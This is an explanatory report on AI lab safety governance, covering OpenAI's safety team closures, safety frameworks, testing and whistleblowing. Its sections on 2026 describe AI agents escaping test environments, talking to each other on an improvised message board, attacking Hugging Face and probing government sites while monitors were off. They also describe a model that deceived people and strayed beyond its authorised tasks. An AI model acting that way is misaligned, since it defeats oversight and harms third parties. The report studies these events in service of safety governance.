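After less than eleven months, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on rigorously testing models under development, with a "very tight feedback loop", than on theories about how to control future ones.

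That summer Altman restated the promise, saying OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This could be a larger amount than the original, but OpenAI could now meet part of the promise through work on its current products, such as making ChatGPT less likely to give offensive answers. The original promise was to fund Superalignment's research on a distant problem, which OpenAI had explicitly described in 2023 as an addition to the safety work on its existing products.

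Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The count depends on whom he considered an AGI safety researcher. Those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders.

### Two years of reorganisation

OpenAI closed or merged more safety teams over the next two years.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | What happened to the staff and their work |
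|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment | About 25 people moved to other teams |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness | Economic research went to the chief economist; other staff joined various teams |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment | Seven people moved; their leader became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | Merged safety and research under one executive | The head of safety systems left; an interim head took over |
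| August 2026 | Denied a report that it had disbanded Preparedness | Separate leads for each kind of risk now report to the head of safety |

These teams did different jobs, so their closures do not all mean the same thing. AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage resigned as the team closed, writing that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. According to Fortune (2024), he did not specify where most of the remaining staff would go.

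Mission Alignment was a much smaller team than Superalignment and had a different purpose, though Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats it as Superalignment's successor. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI probably lost little technical research by closing the team, but it did remove a group whose job was to remind colleagues what the company had promised. Achiam resigned in July 2026, about five months after becoming chief futurist.

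The July 2026 merger affected many more people. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, told staff that month that he was leaving. OpenAI made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety and put its safety teams under her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

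*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the merger, adds that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. A safety researcher's concern might therefore pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reached Altman. In 2023, one of Superalignment's leaders sat on the board that could dismiss Altman.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to identify and prepare for catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

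CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* summarises the newspaper's account, in which Brockman defended the restructuring. He said OpenAI's advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. One source told the newspaper that staff felt "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about whether the company was concentrating enough.

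OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised to readers for its first version of the story and reported only one change to the team: Dylan Scandinaro, hired earlier that year, was no longer head of preparedness.

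The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides mostly agree about the new arrangement but disagree about whether it is still a team. Under this arrangement, different people are responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk, and no head of preparedness brings their work together.

Having someone who considers all of a model's abilities together matters more than the name. A model may be fairly good at hacking and fairly good at planning experiments, and the specialist in each field may judge it acceptable. Someone still has to assess what it could do with both abilities. Jain could do this, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work, while Scandinaro worked only on severe risks.

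### The safety groups at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's safety group grew while OpenAI's shrank. In August 2024 the leaders of DeepMind's group wrote that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in size. They did not publish a headcount or say how much computing power the group had. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher from Berkeley, ran the wider safety organisation, which also worked on Gemini. Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe were among the group's other leaders. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was its executive sponsor, which meant he represented it among the company's leaders.

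Legg had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, so the group had one of its earliest supporters in a senior position for years. This helped DeepMind's researchers keep working on long-term problems, but gave them little say over matters outside their research, as Turner found when he tried to change the Pentagon contract in 2026.

Anthropic hired Leike within two weeks of his resignation from OpenAI, to lead a team working on many of the same problems. TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, a founder of the company and its chief science officer. Schulman also joined Anthropic that August but left after about six months.

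Leike's new position was therefore similar to the one OpenAI later gave Jain, since both reported to someone who was also responsible for making models more capable. The main difference was that Leike reported to Kaplan, one of the founders who had left OpenAI partly over safety. A safety team can do well under a research executive who shares its worries, but this protection has the same weakness as Hassabis's reliance on personal trust at Google.

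### Working inside research or apart from it

OpenAI's leaders have made a serious case for integration. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If a safety researcher notices during training that a model is learning to cheat on its tasks, colleagues can change the training within days. A separate team that first sees the finished model a week before launch can only ask for a delay or accept the risk.

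Integrated staff can also use the lab's best tools. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research, it argued that leading labs were uniquely able to do alignment work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. RLHF spread through the industry because the people who developed it worked alongside those who trained the models.

Superalignment's history also weakens the case for keeping safety staff in a separate team, because such a team is easy to ignore if it controls nothing its colleagues need. Superalignment had famous leaders, its own goal and a public promise of resources, but managers could still turn down its requests for chips.

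The case for separation is that someone who must deliver a model on time will find it hard to judge fairly whether it needs another month of testing, and staff may hesitate to oppose the person who decides their pay and promotion. Banks face a similar conflict of interest, and many let their chief risk officer report directly to the board as well as to the chief executive. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* highlights Chen's remark, in a memo about the merger, that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Chen meant that this made coordination on safety harder, which is a reasonable argument for a single chain of command. But the faster pace also puts more pressure on the person at the top of that chain to keep to the schedule. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganised to cut safety procedures and release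 models faster.

The attack on Hugging Face gives separation its best support. Not For Private Gain (2026) collected what OpenAI and its researchers have disclosed about the events before it:

- On 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began communicating on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed such messages that month but did not understand what they meant.
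- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
- About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

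People close to the work had early access and saw warning signs for weeks, but either they did not understand the signs or no colleague had both the authority and the will to stop the tests. A separate team might have stopped the tests on 27 June, when doing so would only have delayed an evaluation. It might also have misread the signs or never heard about them. Not For Private Gain campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and tends to interpret the company's conduct harshly, but most of these details come from OpenAI.

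A lab can combine the two approaches by placing safety researchers in the teams that build models and having someone else decide on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly does this. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision and can delay a release, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris.

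The committee therefore has the separate authority that the safety teams lack, but it depends on them for information. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company, and could not establish whether anyone told the directors about the agents' earlier escapes. Christiano, who has led alignment research, joined the committee in September 2026, but he still needs people at the company to tell him about problems.

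### What outsiders can look for

A delayed or cancelled release is the clearest sign that safety oversight at a lab is independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. He said its requests for more information had held up models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long, and a two-day delay would be much weaker evidence of independence than a two-month one.

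Delays are hard to interpret on their own. If integration works as Chen hopes, safety staff will fix most problems during training, and few releases will need to wait. But a lab whose safety staff have no power will also have few delays. Serious incidents can help distinguish the two cases, since a lab with few delays and few incidents may be catching problems early. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, most of the known pauses came after the worst incident, so the company seems to have become more willing to stop after seeing what could go wrong.

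OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The company paused some of its training and evaluation while it put these measures in place. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, and Jain explained the decision publicly. Jain works within the merged structure, so integration did not prevent the company from cancelling an important release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safety staff forced that decision or the company's leaders had already made up their minds.

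OpenAI had made one smaller pause before the Hugging Face attack became public. On 20 July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had given some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then suspended access after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The company wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This case favours integration, because OpenAI learned about the failures from people using the model in their work.

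Spending is another sign, provided the lab says what its figures cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safeguards use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. OpenAI's 2023 promise used the same percentage, but that computing power was for research into controlling future systems, not for monitoring current ones. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors. It said it would not pass the cost on to customers, so it is giving up some revenue or research to pay for the monitoring.

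OpenAI has also begun to bring in people whose careers do not depend on its managers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that researchers from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes, and when the assessors may publish. The assessors could see a model early, as integrated staff do, and criticise it without risking a promotion. OpenAI still decides whom to let in, so whether it invites back an assessor who publishes something damaging will help show how independent they are.

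## Written safety thresholds and testing before release

A safety team can argue for a delay more easily if the company has written down in advance what would justify one. OpenAI had no such document when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Since 2023 the leading labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a lab must have before it trains a model further or releases it. These turned a general habit of caution into promises that outsiders could check. Within three years both OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened or qualified the promises most likely to constrain them.

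### How a safety framework works

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new routes.

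The rules on hacking show how the process works:

1. OpenAI names a danger, in this case AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.
2. It sets a threshold. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
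3. It tests new models against the threshold.
4. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them while it is still developing the model.
5. If the safeguards are missing, the work has to wait.

OpenAI first applied the Critical rules to Astra. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after early tests in August it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. So it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. On 1 September,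 after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

Under this definition, OpenAI still has to judge how many systems count as "many", and whether a failed attack shows that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not find how to draw it out.

### The origin at ARC Evals

The idea came largely from people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano's Alignment Research Center had a group called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher. The group tested whether AI systems could acquire money and computers, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It later became METR, a separate nonprofit.

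METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended that a lab's policy state which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, how the lab would detect them, what it would do if it found them, and how others could check that it had followed the policy. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing. Both had been central to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI six years earlier.

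One of the group's examples was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it would have to stop everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

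ARC Evals wanted the idea to appeal both to people who favoured a halt to AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about what tests would find but could agree in advance on how to respond to each result. Amodei and colleagues had looked for similar common ground in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Some safety researchers were unconvinced by responsible scaling policies (RSPs). *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) collects posts including "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Some readers worried that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation. A month after publishing its post, ARC Evals revised it to clarify that it did not intend this and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

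It had also addressed the possibility that careful labs might slow down while careless ones did not, and suggested that a lab could write in an exception. The lab could continue if it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. Others soon followed.

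| Date | Who | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | To release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | To test regularly for "critical capability levels" and prepare a response to each |
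| May 2024 | 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul | To publish thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them |

The first version of DeepMind's framework was the most tentative. The lab called it exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but the companies made them to governments and agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

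*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by March 2026. Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for this, noting that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted theirs within months of its own. The timing is consistent with this, but ARC Evals had been advising several organisations on such policies, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only influence.

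### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

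OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a changing industry, and the reasoning has some logic. If a criminal can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, a strict rule at OpenAI may drive away customers without protecting anyone. But the last condition still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocks 30%. OpenAI could fall to 40% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the third condition would then limit the drop, and OpenAI's own leaders would judge whether the extra risk was meaningful.

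Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought the view of Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The least careful lab can lower the standard for everyone else, and the clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to such a rival, which is when a lasting norm would have to hold. The clause also requires less than ARC Evals proposed in 2023, which was that a lab going ahead because of its rivals should admit that its work was unsafe. OpenAI instead has to conclude that the change is safe enough, and it has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

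The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with the danger in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. According to Fortune, testing whether a model could spread disinformation went from mandatory to voluntary.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promise. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

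That month the policy led Anthropic to turn on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Its staff had built classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. The company later said that the cost had been reasonable, but that the next levels might be impossible to reach alone.

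On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The same day, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. No public evidence connects the two events. That week Anthropic kept the limit at issue in the Pentagon dispute, despite serious consequences, while giving up a limit in its own policy that had never yet forced it to pause.

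Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some safeguards also required more than any single company could do alone. The RAND Corporation had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

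The results of Anthropic's tests were also less clear than it had expected. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the model could help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but that was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

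Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty. A lab that has to pause when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to decide the model has not crossed it. They also report that Karnofsky, who had helped frame the original idea, led the rewrite.

The two researchers work at GovAI, the centre that Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and at first they disliked the change. They feared Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new duties that came with it. They also thought a company that blamed a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation. But they came to see the new version as more honest, partly because the old promise had never been absolute. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", and in 2024 the company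 widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

The starting point has changed as well. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with looser ones and will tighten them in certain cases. It promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year, if either of these is true:

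- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control, and its own safeguards are worse.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all a few months from a model this powerful, and one of Anthropic's two rivals has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. A promise to stop would matter most in a close race like this, with uneven precautions. Anthropic itself would also judge the evidence, as OpenAI would have done under its Charter's promise to help a careful rival.

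Anthropic did take on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If it considers a risk high, it must say so openly and explain why it is going ahead. If its argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These duties come closer than OpenAI's clause to the candour ARC Evals had asked for, although Anthropic still writes the report, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

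Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later that month empowered the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. Most of the edits were small, but employees will find it harder to hold managers to a rule if the wording changes every month or two.

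### Less time to test, and late system cards

A threshold is useful only if the lab tests for it properly before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after reports that it had cut its safety reviews.

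OpenAI argued that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests let its testing keep pace. It said it would still carry out slower, expert-led reviews. Automated tests are good at checking whether a new model does better than the last one on known problems, but they are less likely to find an ability that nobody thought to look for, the kind the GPT-4 testers had found with more time.

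In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed lapses of its own. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The delay hardly mattered, but the second lapse was more serious because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought the risk was small, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Few companies would have volunteered this, and the disclosure suggests that someone at Anthropic felt bound by the policy's details.

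Labs have also published system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. TechCrunch reported that experts found the card sparse and that it did not mention DeepMind's safety framework. Time reported that in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.

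In each case outsiders objected, and the company made an excuse rather than deny that it should have published a card, which suggests that a norm existed. But people were already using both models, and a lab can decide when the norm applies if it decides which releases are experimental and which models are frontier.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and they also did things on government websites that nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work several times because of such incidents or worrying test results.

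| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | An incident |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run remained on hold | An incident, and early evidence about Astra |
| August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The Critical threshold |
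| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI said that the summer's security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that when OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

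Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly came from a written threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that did take part had therefore not reached the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. The framework was meant mainly to stop customers from misusing a finished model, but the harm came from a lab's own tests of an unfinished one. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the framework.

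OpenAI has since written more specific rules about when to stop. If its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the staff who noticed suspicious activity in June and advised that stopping was not required would have had to justify continuing. By November, a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the most advanced training ran without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

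The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a norm, because OpenAI made it before the public had the model. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were still releasing theirs. But self-interest could also explain the decision, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product and a further escape could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The delay was also short. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

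In the same month as the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies make. The lab would then have to show that going ahead is safe, whereas under a threshold it can go ahead unless its tests reveal a danger. Anthropic's new recommendations for the industry similarly call for a "strong argument" instead of a fixed list of controls. This suits models whose abilities are hard to measure, but a requirement for a strong argument is easier to interpret loosely than a list, particularly when the lab that wants to go ahead decides whether the argument is good enough.

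### Lab leaders ask for a slower pace

By autumn the heads of the leading labs were asking for limits that would apply to their rivals too. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and allowing the government to block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

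On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as safety improves. Before each further step, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify where the limit would be or how a lab would pass. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone falls behind, and that its own pause had weakened its competitive position.

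OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to tell when a model reaches a limit. A lab can calculate perplexity early and with little computation. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to work together, but he warned that the measure was easy to manipulate and missed much of what makes a model capable. A lab could keep a model's perplexity within the limit while making it far more powerful through reinforcement learning.

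These proposals echo Anthropic's statement in February that one company cannot safely stop alone. They are also convenient for the labs, since a leader can call for a collective slowdown without giving anything up unless others agree. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards whether or not the government helps. If the labs are serious, they could start by agreeing among themselves on a threshold and a test for it, which they had not done by early December.

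### What the law now requires

Legislators have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

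The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which would be much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

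In 2024, a lab that quietly skipped its own tests risked only embarrassment, but now it could be investigated even if nobody on its staff objects. California still lets each company choose its own thresholds, and a company may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state can therefore penalize a lab for breaking its commitments but not for withdrawing them, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise labs to promise less.

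OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework depends on legal thresholds for how much computing a developer used to train a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary policy that doesn't depend on those thresholds and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Outsiders still depend mainly on the labs' sense of obligation for the promises that appear only in the voluntary documents.

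The European rules may soon have their first serious test. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, because agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could punish a lab for releasing a dangerous model but not for losing control of one while testing it.

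## Whether staff can object openly

A lab's voluntary promises have force only if somebody notices when the lab breaks them, and the people best placed to notice are usually its employees. Early safety staff relied on being able to disagree about risk with colleagues and managers and, if necessary, in public. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, described this openness as a feature of the company since its founding.

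Open objections from staff did OpenAI little harm while it had nothing to sell. A critic can now lower the company's value, tell a competitor something useful or prompt an investigation, so managers have more reason to want staff to keep quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity (equity they had already earned). The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the article, former staff also described a culture that discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

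Companies often cancel equity that a departing employee has not yet earned, but they rarely threaten to take back equity the employee has already earned. For many people at OpenAI, that earned equity was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the agreement, told the New York Times that he had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million. The secrecy made the agreements more effective, because outsiders could not distinguish former employees who had no complaints from those who stayed silent to keep their equity.

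Altman responded within a day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In June it gave former staff the same selling limits as current staff in the share sales it organised. People could rarely sell their shares any other way.

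The reversal did not change confidentiality obligations, so a former researcher could now call OpenAI reckless but could not necessarily disclose the test result behind that judgment. That July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US financial regulator about other terms in OpenAI's staff agreements, including one that they said required employees to get the company's permission before giving information to the authorities.

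OpenAI gave up the agreements within a week, before any court or regulator had ordered it to. Its leaders evidently felt they could not defend them in public. But people inside OpenAI had written, approved and enforced the agreements, and the company acted only after a journalist found out.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, one current and one former, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was among them. Six of the thirteen, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, did not give their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat printed in full:

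- **Criticism.** A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- **Anonymous reports.** It will provide a way for current and former staff to raise concerns anonymously with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open discussion.** It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
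- **Last resort.** It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. They said many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, which meant a lab could train a dangerous model without breaking any law.

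Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. This made their claims hard to assess. But the signatories were asking for permission to give those details, and several were still bound by confidentiality or could lose their jobs.

### What the labs and California adopted

The labs have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had dropped most of its bans on criticism before the letter appeared. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October it wrote into its scaling policy that it would not use such agreements to discourage staff from speaking publicly about safety, or to hide that an agreement existed.

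Anthropic also lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of the scaling policy. OpenAI has a hotline for anonymous complaints, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so only after the exit agreements became public. No leading lab is known to have accepted the fourth principle, which would let each employee decide when the other routes had failed.

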